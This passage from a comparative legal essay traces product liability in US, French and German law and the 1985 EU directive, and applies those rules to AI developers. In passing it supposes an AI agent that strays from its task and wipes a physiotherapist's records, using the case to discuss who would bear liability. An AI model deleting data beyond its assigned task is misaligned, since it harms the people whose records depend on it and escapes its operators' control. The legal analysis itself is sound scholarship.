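Priest argued that the drafters of section 402A had only manufacturing defects in mind, noting that 51 of the 54 examples in their comments were of that kind. If so, judges stretched the rule well beyond its purpose when they began applying it to designs and warnings in the late 1960s. They had little other guidance. The section did not define a defect, and its comments described an unreasonably dangerous product as one more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Priest thought the drafters meant this to limit liability, but courts made it a test for finding designs defective.

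The California court tried to resolve this in a case about a loader, a large machine that raises building materials on forks. In August 1970, Ray Barker filled in for the absent regular operator at a site in Santa Cruz, though he had driven the loader only a few times. He was lifting lumber towards a second storey, on ground that sloped sharply in several directions, when the load seemed to tip. His workmates shouted to him to jump, and when he did, a falling piece of lumber hit him.

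In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), the California Supreme Court gave claimants two ways to prove that a design was defective. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in any foreseeable use, or they can show that the design caused the injury, in which case the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had told the jury that the design was defective only if it was unreasonably dangerous for its intended use, and the jury had found for the manufacturer.

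Barker might well have lost under the consumer-expectations test. The manufacturer's experts said that an experienced operator would know that a loader is not a crane and should not be used on steep ground. The test also excuses a manufacturer when the danger is obvious, a result the court had already rejected in a case about a lawnmower with an obvious unguarded hole.

Under the second test, the jury would consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would cost, and what new problems it would bring. Barker's expert argued for outriggers, arms that fold out to steady the machine. A competitor offered them as an option on a taller loader, so they were feasible. The defence replied that no loader of similar height had them and that they would turn the machine into a crane. It also argued that the seat belt Barker wanted could trap a driver who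 needed to get out.

Suppose, using invented figures, that outriggers add $2,000 to the price of each loader and prevent one $300,000 accident for every hundred loaders. They save an average of $3,000 a loader, which is more than they cost, so the design without them fails. If they prevent only one accident for every three hundred loaders, they save $1,000 a loader, and the design without them passes unless the extra stability has other benefits. In a real trial, most of these numbers are in the manufacturer's files, which is why the court made the manufacturer prove its case.

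An association of claimants' lawyers objected that weighing costs and benefits reintroduced negligence. The court answered that a careful manufacturer could still lose, because the jury was to judge the product with hindsight, not the designers' conduct. The distinction matters when the manufacturer could not have known of the danger, but in most cases it makes little difference, since a careful firm would usually have changed a design that fails the test.

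### Asbestos and the unknowable danger

Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until 1969, and breathed asbestos dust for much of that time. He sued the manufacturers and died before the trial. The jury found that he had been careless about his own safety, which under Texas law at the time barred his negligence claim. It still awarded his widow about $79,000 because the manufacturers were strictly liable for failing to warn him.

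A federal appeals court upheld the verdict in *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973). The court held each manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert in its field, who keeps up with the science and tests the products. The manufacturer had to warn of any danger such an expert could have foreseen. Although the court called this liability strict, it depended on what was knowable. Thousands of other workers sued over the next decade.

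In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court removed that limit. Pipefitters, electricians and other workers, some exposed as early as the 1930s, sued asbestos manufacturers in six related cases. The manufacturers said that until the 1960s doctors thought only workers in asbestos textile mills were in danger, so nobody could have warned insulation workers. A federal judge in Texas had dated the industry's knowledge to the mid-1930s. The New Jersey court assumed, without deciding, that the manufacturers were right, and held that this was no defense.

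The judges reasoned from earlier New Jersey cases, in which a court asked whether a manufacturer that knew everything about its product would have been negligent to sell it. If the law treats the manufacturer as knowing of the danger, it doesn't matter whether anyone could have known. The judges denied that they were asking for the impossible, because they were requiring sellers to compensate people the product had made ill, not blaming manufacturers for failing to warn. They also borrowed an argument from Page Keeton, one of Prosser's advisers, that manufacturers were already liable for dangers only a genius could have discovered and so should be liable for dangers nobody could have discovered.

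The judges added that liability would encourage safety research and spare juries a confusing argument about what scientists could have known decades earlier. The second reason is stronger, because research cannot find what is undiscoverable. A manufacturer in 1940 also could not set aside money for a disease it had no means of predicting, which weakens Traynor's argument about insurance. In August 1982, seven weeks after the ruling, Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy with about 16,500 asbestos suits pending. Most of those were outside New Jersey, so *Beshada* could only have been a small part of the cause.

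The same court retreated from *Beshada* within two years. A tetracycline antibiotic that Carol Ann Feldman took as a small child had turned her teeth grey. The manufacturer, Lederle, said nobody knew of this side effect when it wrote the drug's literature. A jury believed the company, and an intermediate court reached the same result after being told to reconsider the case in light of *Beshada*. In *Feldman v. Lederle* (1984), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is liable for failing to warn only if it knew or should have known of the danger, though the manufacturer has to prove that the danger was not knowable. This rule is close to the development-risk defence that European countries were then negotiating.

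The judges said they were confining *Beshada* to its circumstances rather than overruling it, and gave little reason why asbestos should be treated differently from a drug. The odd result has lasted, and in 2020 the New Jersey Supreme Court still described *Beshada* as making asbestos manufacturers liable for undiscoverable dangers. California faced the same question in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), where the claimant had tried to exclude all evidence of what scientists knew. Its supreme court let the manufacturers use that evidence against a claim of failure to warn, even though the product was asbestos.

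### Congress and the states respond

Lederle also made vaccines. According to the US Supreme Court's account in *Bruesewicz v. Wyeth* (2011), parents filed nine suits over the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and Lederle, the third, estimated that its possible liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

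Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986. A tax on each dose pays for a fund, and a family that believes a vaccine harmed its child must claim from the fund before suing a manufacturer. The family need not prove a defect. If the injury appears in an official table and began within a set time, officials presume the vaccine caused it. The Act limits payments for pain and suffering to $250,000. A family can refuse the award and sue, but the manufacturer is not liable for side effects that were unavoidable in a properly made vaccine with proper warnings. A court would have found it difficult to combine easier compensation with limited liability in this way, because courts cannot levy taxes.

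The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 was simpler and more favorable to manufacturers. It bars most suits against the makers of small private planes and their parts once eighteen years have passed since delivery. American firms delivered nearly 18,000 such planes in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna, which had stopped building piston-engined models in 1986, started again after the Act passed. Liability probably did not cause the whole slump, since fuel had become expensive and many used planes were for sale.

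Congress never enacted a general product liability law. In 1996 it passed a bill that would have capped punitive damages, but President Clinton vetoed it. Many states did pass laws that limited damages for pain and suffering, barred claims over old products, or gave manufacturers a defence if they had used the best knowledge of the time. Under New Jersey's 1987 act, courts judge a warning by what a prudent manufacturer would have said, much as in *Feldman*. Drake (2011), in *Tort Reform and American Political Economy*, argues that judges were mainly responsible for expanding liability and finds that the states reacted forcefully enough to thwart the movement's larger aims.

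Manufacturers told legislators that liability was discouraging new products, and two economic studies tested the claim. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared manufacturers' research spending with their liability costs in the early 1980s. At low and moderate liability costs, more liability went with more research, and at the average it raised the ratio of research spending to sales by about 15 per cent. At very high costs the effect turned negative. The link was stronger for research on products than on production methods, which makes sense if firms were trying to avoid design claims. But the study compared firms under existing law rather than before and after a change in it, so some of the link may exist because inventive firms sell newer and riskier products.

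*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, 2022) has a cleaner test. Around 1990 a series of jaw implants failed and their manufacturer, Vitek, went bankrupt. Patients sued DuPont, which had sold Vitek a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent far more defending them than it had earned from the sales, and it and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices, before and after, and found that implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others. Patents on the materials themselves did not fall significantly, probably because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business.

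Patents are only a rough measure, and some of the missing implants might have been as bad as Vitek's. Still, the two studies are consistent with each other. Ordinary liability seems to have made manufacturers invest in safer designs, while the damage to innovation came when a supplier faced a large risk for a small profit. In 1998 Congress passed an act protecting most suppliers of implant materials from such suits. A company that licenses an AI model cheaply to thousands of other firms is in much the same position as those suppliers, though model developers generally earn more from their customers than DuPont did from Vitek.

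### Fault returns to design cases

The American Law Institute describes its third Restatement on products as replacing section 402A with a separate standard for each kind of defect. Law professors James Henderson and Aaron Twerski drafted the text, which the Institute's members approved in May 1997 (Henderson 1997) and the Institute published in 1998. Manufacturing defects remain subject to strict liability. A design is defective only if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. The test for warnings is similar, and both tests are limited to foreseeable risks, which excludes the dangers that *Beshada* had covered.

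| | *Barker*: expectations | *Barker*: risk against benefit | Third Restatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claimant must prove** | Less safe than an ordinary consumer expects | Design caused the injury | A reasonable alternative design existed |
| **Manufacturer must prove** | Nothing | Benefits outweigh risks | Nothing |
| **Dangers that count** | Those a consumer would not expect | Those apparent with hindsight | Those foreseeable at the time of sale |

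Under the new rule, Barker would have needed an expert to show that a loader with outriggers was practical and worth the money, whereas the court in *Barker* had required the manufacturer to show that it was not.

Supporters of the change could say that it only admitted what judges were already doing. In 1978, the year of *Barker*, New Jersey's court had described strict liability for designs as negligence with knowledge of the danger assumed. Critics could answer that not having to prove that knowledge, and the shift in the burden of proof, were exactly what victims had gained. *Is the Third Restatement of Design Defect a Defective Product?* (Keating 2024) points out that it is hard for a Restatement to present the law "as it is" when fifty states make it separately. The same complaint applies to Prosser's 1965 Restatement, which had far fewer cases behind it. According to a review on the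 legal site Jotwell, the Third Restatement's two drafters went on to propose that claimants in warning cases should also have to offer a reasonable alternative warning.

The states have not agreed on the new rule either. California kept *Barker*. Wisconsin's legislature passed a statute that seemed to adopt the third Restatement. But the State Bar of Wisconsin reports that the state's supreme court read it as a mixture of the second and third Restatements, with consumer expectations still part of the test.

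### Speed, predictability and reach

In 1901, a New York court refused to infer negligence in an exploding-bottle case that the *Escola* majority later listed. California adopted strict liability sixty-two years after that decision and nineteen years after Traynor's opinion in *Escola*. Most states took more than seventy years from the 1901 decision. Once there was a text to copy, forty-one states adopted the rule within a decade, and precedent alone had never changed the privity rule that quickly. Congress acted faster still on vaccines, about five years after the suits began to multiply, although the compensation fund did not open until 1988. Parents of injured children had complained for years, but legislators acted when the last manufacturer was threatening to leave the market.

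Predictability depended on the kind of defect. Once a state had accepted strict liability, a lawyer could be confident about a bottle that exploded or a wheel with rotten spokes. But between 1981 and 1984, no lawyer could have reliably advised a New Jersey manufacturer about liability for unknown dangers, and the rule still varies from state to state. Statutes were more predictable where they set a number, such as the eighteen-year age limit for planes. Where the wording was open to interpretation, lawyers argued over it as they would over a precedent. The Supreme Court did not settle until 2011 that the vaccine Act's reference to "unavoidable" side effects ruled out claims over a vaccine's design.

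Judges took a rule that began with food and applied it to loaders, drugs and insulation without anyone rewriting it. The expectations test is the hardest to apply to new technology, since ordinary people have no settled idea of how safe an AI agent should be. Weighing risk against benefit works better, but only if the manufacturer bears the burden of proof. A claimant who must propose a better design for a model that its own engineers cannot explain is in a worse position than Escola was. Courts must also first decide whether software is a product. The rule has never been much use to someone who loses only money. In 1965 Traynor himself refused to extend it to such losses, in a case about a truck that bounced too violently for its owner to use in his haulage business.

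## How French and German judges made manufacturers liable

American judges built strict liability out of earlier judgments, but French and German judges had to start from civil codes that made fault the normal ground of liability outside contract. French judges found a no-fault rule in a clause that the drafters of 1804 had not meant as a rule. German judges kept the requirement of fault but made the manufacturer prove that it had taken care.

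### The tug, the lorry and the stolen car

Article 1382 of the French Civil Code made anyone who caused damage through fault pay for it. Article 1384, which has been article 1242 since 2016, began by adding that people are also liable for damage done by things in their custody. Wagner (2012) explains in *Custodian's Liability* that the drafters meant this clause only to introduce the next two articles, on animals and defective buildings. French courts long read it that way. In 1870 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, still expected the victim of a boiler explosion to prove fault.

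An engine explosion killed Teffaine, a mechanic on a steam tug, and the lower courts traced it to a faulty weld. According to Feldman, his widow sued the tug's owners, who brought the engine's builder, Oriolle, into the case, *Guissez, Cousin & Oriolle v. Teffaine*. In June 1896 the Cour de cassation held the owners liable under the opening clause of article 1384. The owners could not avoid liability by showing that the builder was to blame or that the defect was hidden, but the builder had to reimburse them. *Risks and Uncertainties of Scientific Innovations in French Liability Law* (Vergès, 2014) treats the ruling as the start of strict liability in France. Wagner reads it as creating only a presumption of fault, which an owner could still rebut.

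In April 1898 Parliament gave injured workers automatic, capped compensation, so a widow in Madame Teffaine's position no longer needed the clause. Lawyers tried the clause on other accidents instead. In 1920 the Cour de cassation applied it to a fire that had spread from barrels of resin at a railway station in Bordeaux. Two years later Parliament amended the article to require proof of fault for fires. The text in mafr.fr's *Article 1384* (2011) shows that this exception was still in force in 2002.

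In April 1925 a lorry belonging to a shop in Belfort knocked down and injured a girl named Lise Jand'heur. Two appeal courts in turn refused to apply the clause. They reasoned that a lorry with a driver does not act by itself, so the driver had caused the accident and the girl's family had to prove his fault. In February 1930 all the chambers of the Cour de cassation, sitting together, disagreed. They held that the code does not distinguish between things that a human hand sets in motion and things that move on their own, and that a custodian was liable even if the thing had no defect. He could escape liability only by proving that the accident had an external cause that he could neither foresee nor avoid. It was not enough to show that he had done nothing wrong, or that nobody knew what had caused the accident.

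The court had not yet defined who counted as a custodian, though it was usually the owner. On the night of 24 December 1929 a thief took Dr Franck's car from a street in Nancy, where Franck's son had parked it, and killed a postman with it. Nobody found the thief, so the postman's family sued Franck. In December 1941 the united chambers held that Franck no longer had custody of the car because he had lost its "use, direction and control", so after twelve years the family got nothing. mafr.fr's *Jurisprudence. Cbres Réunies, 2 décembre 1941, Franck* calls this result harsh and notes that Geneviève Viney, a leading French scholar of liability, would rather tie custody more closely to ownership. Courts still presume that the owner is the custodian, but the owner can prove otherwise.

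### Who has custody of a thing that another firm built?

Custody in this sense suits car accidents better than accidents with defective products, because the manufacturer has usually handed a product over by the time it injures somebody. The Cour de cassation addressed this problem in 1956, after a cylinder of liquid oxygen exploded while a carrier was unloading it. The expert could not find the cause. The court did not accept that handling the cylinder was enough to make the carrier its custodian. According to Vergès, the court found that custody stayed with the manufacturer, which had kept supervision and control of the cylinder given the particular nature of such containers.

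Scholars had already proposed a theory to fit such cases. One person can have custody of a thing's structure, and so answer for its internal defects, while another has custody of its behaviour and answers for how it is handled. The distinction worked best for things that explode. In the Cour de cassation's *Dame Pouyanne v. Société anonyme Volcker* (1981), a cider bottle had burst and injured a shop assistant. The appeal court rejected her claim because only she could testify that the bottle had exploded spontaneously. The Cour de cassation reversed that decision because the bottle was intrinsically dangerous and the custodian had to prove an outside cause. A later commentary on the case concludes more generally that when nobody can establish the cause, courts presume an internal defect, for which the custodian of the structure is liable. In California, Gladys Escola had needed an engineer's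 evidence about bottle testing to reach a similar result.

If French courts applied this theory to the AI agent that wiped the physiotherapist's records, the architects would probably have custody of its behaviour, since they chose its task and gave it access. Whoever built the agent would have custody of its structure. The builder would be presumed responsible for an unexplained deletion, so the physiotherapist would not have to explain how the model works internally. The builder would also have a weaker claim than the oxygen company to have lost control, because a firm that runs a model on its own servers can watch it, change it and switch it off. But the theory assumes a single builder. If a software company had adapted a developer's model, the physiotherapist would again have to find out which of them made the mistake.

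The architects might cite *Franck* and argue that they, too, had lost control. I doubt this would work, because Franck lost custody to a thief, while an agent that strays from its task has not passed into anyone else's hands. It would also be hard to plead that the deletion was unforeseeable, because the defence requires the event to be external as well.

There are two serious obstacles. The first is that French courts apply the distinction only to things with a dangerous dynamism of their own. *Overview France*, a report from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), lists cases where they refused to apply it to medicines, supermarket trolleys and, in 2003, cigarettes. It also quotes Patrice Jourdain, a specialist in the field, who in 2007 called the distinction practically obsolete. An agent that chooses its own actions seems a better candidate than a trolley,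 but it is not dangerous in the way an explosive object is. The second obstacle is that an agent may not be a "thing". The courts have applied the clause to gases, electricity and X-rays, but the French Ministry of Justice's *Reform bill on civil liability* (2017) would limit it to "corporeal things", which would exclude software.

### What a seller is presumed to know

French buyers could also sue the manufacturer under the law of sale. The code made a seller guarantee goods against hidden defects, but the buyer could recover damages beyond the price only if the seller had known of the defect. That would have excluded most accident victims. In the 1950s, according to BIICL, the courts began to presume that a professional seller knows of defects in what it sells. They later stopped letting sellers rebut the presumption, which in effect made professional sellers strictly liable, even for defects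 they didn't know about.

French courts also passed the guarantee down the chain of sale. If a manufacturer sells to a wholesaler, the wholesaler to a shop and the shop to a customer, the customer can sue the manufacturer under the guarantee even though the two have no contract. Privity was therefore never as great an obstacle for French buyers as it was for MacPherson. Traynor argued for the same kind of direct claim in *Escola*.

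The guarantee protected only buyers, who had to sue within a "short time" of discovering the defect. Courts decided bystanders' claims under the general article on fault, and in 1972 the Cour de cassation held that supplying a defective product was enough to establish fault. The court was also stricter than most American courts about unknowable dangers. In July 1996 it held suppliers of infected blood liable although nobody could have detected the infection, as Texas Law's *Cour de Cassation — Tort Law — Producer's liability* records. *Beshada* had applied the same rule to asbestos. The 1985 European directive on defective products eventually replaced some of these French rules.

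### Desmares and the statute of 1985

Most claims under the *Jand'heur* rule were about road accidents, and the outcome often depended on whether the victim had also been careless. A pedestrian who stepped into the road without looking could lose part of her compensation, and insurers argued over the percentage. A driver named Desmares hit a couple crossing an avenue, and it was unclear whether they had been on the pedestrian crossing. In July 1982 the Cour de cassation held that this did not matter. Only *force majeure*, meaning an external, unforeseeable and unavoidable event, could relieve the custodian of liability, so a victim's ordinary carelessness would no longer reduce the award.

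Lawyers widely read the *Desmares* ruling as a provocation meant to make Parliament act. Reformers had proposed a special regime for road accidents since the 1960s without success. Some lower courts refused to follow *Desmares*, so victims with the same injuries and the same conduct received different compensation in different places. Delebecque writes in *La responsabilité du fait des choses* that the legislature then felt an even more pressing need to intervene. Parliament passed a statute in July 1985 on the initiative of the justice minister, Robert Badinter.

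Under the statute, a driver cannot plead *force majeure* against a victim. Pedestrians, cyclists and passengers recover in full for bodily injury unless their own inexcusable fault was the only cause of the accident. Children under sixteen, people over seventy and severely disabled people lose their claim only if they deliberately sought the harm. Injured drivers have less protection because their own fault still counts against them. The insurer must offer compensation within a fixed time.

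A court could have moved towards the statute's rule on pedestrians, but it would have struggled to choose the age limits and could not have set deadlines for insurers. In April 1987 the Cour de cassation abandoned *Desmares* for accidents that the statute did not cover and went back to reducing awards for the victim's fault. That supports the view that the judges had meant *Desmares* as a message to Parliament, though they never admitted it.

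### Four thousand chickens

Germany's code, in force since 1900, had no clause like the one in article 1384. It required the claimant to prove fault, and it let an employer escape liability for an employee's mistake by showing it had chosen and supervised the employee carefully. A German bakery could therefore avoid paying for harm caused by its careless driver, but an English bakery could not. In 1956 the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, let manufacturers use this defence for mistakes in production and refused to presume that they had been at fault.

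In November 1963 a vet inoculated a farmer's chickens against fowl pest. A few days later the disease broke out and more than 4,000 birds died. It also broke out on other farms that had used the same batch of vaccine, and tests found bacteria and live virus in some of the bottles. A public institute had approved the batch before the manufacturer bottled it. The manufacturer filled its larger bottles by hand in a closed room under ultraviolet light, with the vaccine exposed to the air. An expert thought that bacteria had probably got in then and reactivated the virus.

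The farmer had bought nothing from the company, and the lower courts let her win by relying on the vet's contract. The Bundesgerichtshof rejected this approach in *BGHZ 51, 91* (1968), usually called the fowl-pest judgment. It also rejected the theory that a manufacturer's advertising amounts to a promise to the user, because it thought no reasonable user would take it for one. Some scholars wanted strict liability, but the court thought that extending it to products was "forbidden to judges". The German legislature had imposed strict liability in particular statutes, mostly with limits on the amount, and the court left the legislature to decide whether to add another.

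The court then upheld the award on a different ground. Someone injured by an industrial product must still prove that it was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The manufacturer must then explain how the defect arose and show that it was not to blame. If the cause stays unknown, the manufacturer loses. The court reasoned that the company had organised the production and could investigate it, whereas a farmer could hardly find out whether the management, a workman or a machine had failed. Traynor had used almost the same argument in 1944 to justify liability without fault. The German judges concluded only that the burden of proof should move, and found support in an article of the code that already made the owner of a collapsed building prove that he had taken care.

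The vaccine company tried to meet the burden through its own expert, who testified that its methods met normal requirements and that contamination could have happened even with every precaution. But the same expert had recommended better sterilising equipment and a cleaner bench for filling bottles. The court held that the company had not met the burden, because these improvements would not have been too expensive and might have prevented the contamination. In practice this comes close to strict liability for production mistakes, since a manufacturer with a contaminated product will seldom be able to show that nothing could have been done better.

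The judges at first left open whether small firms should carry the same burden, but in 1991 they extended it to a small business whose food had infected guests at a wedding breakfast with salmonella, according to Texas Law's *Tort Law — Product Liability (Produkthaftung)*. In a 1988 case about an exploding drinks bottle, they expected the producer to have inspection records that could show the bottle was sound when it left the plant. A similar rule for AI agents would press developers to keep logs and test results, because a developer without them could not clear itself.

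### The duty to keep watching

In Germany, a manufacturer's duty of care continues after it sells the product. In 1981 the Bundesgerichtshof decided cases brought by apple growers whose fungicide had stopped working because the fungus had become resistant. The court held that a manufacturer must keep monitoring the scientific literature and its customers' complaints, and must warn users if a danger appears.

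In 1986 the German court went further. A motorcyclist had died after a handlebar fairing from another company made his Honda unstable at high speed. Although the motorcycle was sound when Honda sold it, the court held that Honda had to watch for dangers from combining its motorcycle with other firms' accessories, at least where such accessories were in common use, and to warn riders of those dangers. In a 2008 case about hospital-style beds for home care, the court held that this duty usually does not require manufacturers to pay for repairs, and that a warning is enough if it lets owners protect themselves.

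These cases concern what happens after a product is sold, which the American tests for a defect mostly leave aside because they assess the product as it was at the time of sale. An AI agent's capabilities change whenever somebody connects it to a new tool, much as the Honda changed when its owner fitted a fairing. The agent's developer can often observe this change, whereas Honda had to wait for accident reports.

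French courts reached a comparable result by applying ordinary fault rules. Until the 1970s UCB Pharma sold Distilbène, a hormone drug for preventing miscarriage that caused cancer in some daughters of women who took it. Vergès reports that the scientific literature had pointed to the danger since the 1950s. In 2006 the Cour de cassation held that the company had breached a duty of vigilance by taking no precautions.

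### Thalidomide

German judges never had to rule on liability for the country's worst product disaster. Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in West Germany in 1957 as Contergan, an over-the-counter sedative. Doctors linked it to severe malformations in babies whose mothers had taken it early in pregnancy, and Grünenthal withdrew it in November 1961. About 5,000 affected children were born in West Germany, and many died as infants.

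The children's parents would have had a hard case, because they had to prove that the drug had caused each child's injuries and that Grünenthal had been careless by the standards of the 1950s, when companies did not routinely test drugs on pregnant animals. The fowl-pest judgment would have moved the burden of proof to Grünenthal, but it came too late for most of the dispute, and the company could still have won by showing that the danger was unforeseeable.

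Prosecutors charged several of Grünenthal's managers and scientists, and the trial opened near Aachen in May 1968. In April 1970, while the trial was still going on, the company agreed to pay 100 million marks in return for the families giving up their claims. The court ended the trial in December 1970 without a verdict, although it said in its closing order that thalidomide had caused the malformations.

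An ordinary lawsuit could not divide a fixed sum among thousands of children. In 1971 the federal parliament passed a statute that put the money into a public foundation, added public funds, and set pensions according to the severity of each child's injuries. The statute also extinguished remaining claims against Grünenthal. Some families objected that the state had taken their rights away, but the Constitutional Court upheld the arrangement in 1976. The original fund ran out while the victims were still young, so the state had to keep adding money.

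The same year, parliament passed a new Medicines Act. It required companies to show that a drug was safe and effective before selling it, and from 1978 it made them strictly liable for deaths and serious injuries from drugs whose harmful effects went beyond what medical science considered acceptable. They were liable even for dangers that nobody could have known about when they sold the drug. In return, the Act capped the amount each victim could recover. It also required companies to hold insurance or an equivalent guarantee. The Act created the strict liability that judges had refused to create in 1968, but only for human medicines.

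### How much room a code leaves

The French cases make it hard to believe that civil-law judges only pronounce the words of the law, as Montesquieu said of judges and common lawyers have often imagined. Wagner points out that Belgium and Luxembourg copied article 1384 word for word. Luxembourg's courts followed the French ones closely, while Belgium's highest court imposed liability only where the thing had a defect, so the text alone can't have decided the rule.

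The French code even pushed judges towards making law. Under article 4, a judge who refuses to decide a case because the law is silent or obscure may be prosecuted, according to the English version published by ICNL, a non-profit law centre. Article 5 forbids judges to lay down general rules, but a short formula that the highest court keeps repeating has much the same effect as a general rule.

German judges had less room than French judges, or thought they did. They had no loosely worded clause like the one available in France, and they treated the existing strict liability statutes as a sign that the legislature had kept the subject for itself. When they moved the burden of proof, they pointed to a neighbouring article that already did so. How much freedom judges have seems to depend more on how the code is worded, and on what they think their job is, than on whether the law is codified.

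A critic could still object that the French judges had no authority to make this rule. They based it on words that the drafters wrote as an introduction, and a shopkeeper in Belfort who read the code in 1925 could not have known that he would be liable for his lorry without fault. I think the objection is right about the text but only half right about the shopkeeper. After 1896 any lawyer could have warned him that the clause might apply to him, though not how far courts would extend it, and two appeal courts thought it did not cover him. The vaccine company is a stronger example of a defendant held to a rule it could not have foreseen. It bottled its vaccine in 1963, when the leading judgment said that courts would not presume fault, and lost in 1968 under a rule that did. But common-law judges also applied a new rule to Buick's past conduct, so the problem is not limited to judges who interpret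 a code.

### Judged on speed, predictability and reach

The French courts took twenty-six years, from the boiler case of 1870 to *Teffaine*, to stop requiring victims of machines to prove fault, and another thirty-four to settle on strict liability. The English courts took ninety years to end the privity rule, and the rule the French courts reached in sixty was more generous to victims. The Bundesgerichtshof took twelve years to reverse its 1956 position. Strict liability for medicines began sixteen years after thalidomide was withdrawn, which is slow for a scandal on that scale. The French Parliament took only three years to respond to *Desmares*, but by then cars had been killing pedestrians for most of the century.

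The French rule was hard to predict while it was developing, partly because the Cour de cassation's judgments are very short and seldom give reasons. The cider-bottle ruling is less than a page long, while the German fowl-pest judgment discusses each rejected theory at length, so a German lawyer could see what the court would probably refuse next. But the 1930 French formula has lasted for most of a century, and it is easy to apply in the ordinary case where a moving object hits somebody.

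The French rule reached further than any other rule of its time, because custody does not depend on the kind of machine. It also covers, in principle, any kind of damage, so the physiotherapist could claim for her lost appointments if an agent counts as a thing. The German rule fits software better, because a developer knows far more about how it built a model than a stranger could find out. But it protects only listed interests such as health and property. At least one German appeal court has treated wiping data as damage to the disk that held it, which helps the disk's owner but not a physiotherapist who rents cloud storage.

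## The 1985 European directive on defective products

In the mid-1970s, most countries in the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, still required victims of defective products to prove that the manufacturer had been careless. France and Germany had gone further by different routes. The Community set out to replace these national rules with a single one, using a directive that each member state had to implement through its own statute. Agreeing on the text took nine years, and the last country to implement it took almost thirteen more.

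### Nine years of bargaining

The Commission of the European Communities, which drafts European laws, sent its *Proposal for a Council Directive relating to the approximation of the laws* (1976) to national ministers in September 1976. The proposal would have made producers liable without fault, even for defects that nobody could have discovered when the product went on sale. The Commission gave both a commercial and a humane reason. Manufacturers in countries with strict rules had costs that their foreign competitors escaped, and victims in countries with lenient rules could hardly prove what had gone wrong inside a factory. It thought Germany's presumption of fault was too weak, because a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that it had taken every precaution. Like Traynor in 1944, it argued that a producer could spread the cost of accidents over the price of all its goods.

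To balance this strictness, the drafters proposed ending liability ten years after a product went on the market and capping it at 25 million units of account, a forerunner of the euro, for all the injuries from one defect. They believed that nobody could insure an unlimited risk at a reasonable price, and that manufacturers facing one would stop developing new products. For rare disasters on the scale of thalidomide, they expected the public to help.

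A British minister told Parliament that every government had a veto and that two disagreements had held up the text for years (Hansard, 1985). The governments disagreed over the ceiling on liability and over the development-risk defence, under which a producer escapes liability if the state of knowledge when it supplied the product did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Britain wanted the defence and no ceiling. The governments eventually agreed to let each country choose on both points.

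| | 1976 proposal | 1985 directive | What a country could choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Undiscoverable defects** | Producer liable | Producer not liable | To make the producer liable |
| **Ceiling on injury claims** | 25 million units for each defect | None | A ceiling of at least 70 million ECU |
| **Unprocessed farm produce** | Included | Excluded | To include it |
| **Time to transpose** | Eighteen months | Three years | No choice |

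A minister told the Commons in July 1985 that the alternative to this compromise was another decade or more without agreement, according to Hansard. In a Lords debate reported in Hansard's *EC Consumer Affairs*, Lord Allen of Abbeydale worried that drug companies could operate in Britain knowing they would escape liability if things went wrong. The minister replied that a partly harmonised system was better than none. Allen's concern was reasonable, because thalidomide had done much to start the reform and the defence might have protected its manufacturer.

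The ministers adopted the directive on 25 July 1985 and gave the member states until 30 July 1988 to transpose it. Britain met the deadline with an Act that took effect on 1 March 1988. Ireland, also a common-law country, transposed the directive more than three years late, through the Oireachtas' *Liability for Defective Products Act, 1991* (1991). Germany was more than a year late. France passed its law on 19 May 1998, five years after the European Court of Justice had ruled against it for the delay. French politicians had argued for years over the development-risk defence, which a scandal over infected blood made harder to justify. French victims probably lost little by waiting, because their judges already protected them more than the directive did.

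### What the text requires

The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) makes a producer liable for damage caused by a defect in its product. A product is any movable thing, including a component or raw material, and electricity also counts. "Producer" covers the manufacturer, the maker of a faulty part, a company that puts its own brand on the goods, and whoever imports them into the Community. If the victim cannot identify any of these, she can claim against the shop unless it names its supplier within a reasonable time.

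A product is defective if it "does not provide the safety which a person is entitled to expect". A court takes all the circumstances into account, including how the producer presented the product, what use the producer could reasonably expect, and when the product went on the market. A product is not defective merely because somebody later sells a better one. The test is close to California's consumer-expectations test, but the word "entitled" lets a judge ask what the public may legitimately expect, which can be more or less than people actually expect. The drafters did not separate manufacturing, design and warning defects, as American lawyers do, and did not indicate whether a judge may weigh the cost of a safer design.

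The claimant has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. The producer can then avoid liability by proving one of six defences. Besides the development-risk defence, it can show that it never put the product into circulation, that the defect probably arose after it did so, that it did not make or supply the product in the course of business, or that mandatory regulations required the defect. A component maker can also show that the design of the finished product caused the defect.

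Compensation covers death, personal injury, and damage above 500 ECU (later euros) to property for private use. Each member state decides whether to compensate pain and suffering as well. The claimant must sue within three years of learning what happened and who the producer was, and her rights expire ten years after the producer put that item into circulation. A contract cannot remove these rights.

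### A charger that catches fire

Suppose a factory in Vietnam makes chargers for electric bicycles, a Dutch company imports them, and a German supermarket chain sells them under its own brand. Anna buys one in March 2014, soon after the producers put it into circulation. In June 2021 it overheats and starts a fire that burns her hand and destroys a sofa worth €900, a laptop worth €1,400 that she uses for her translation business, and the charger itself.

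Anna can sue the supermarket, because its brand is on the charger, or the importer, or both. Each owes her the full amount, and they can settle their shares between themselves. A guest hurt in the same fire could sue too, since no contract is needed. An investigator traces the fire to the charger and finds that it kept supplying current to a full battery. This proves the causal link and probably the defect, because people are entitled to expect a charger not to catch fire overnight. Anna does not have to explain how the factory made the mistake.

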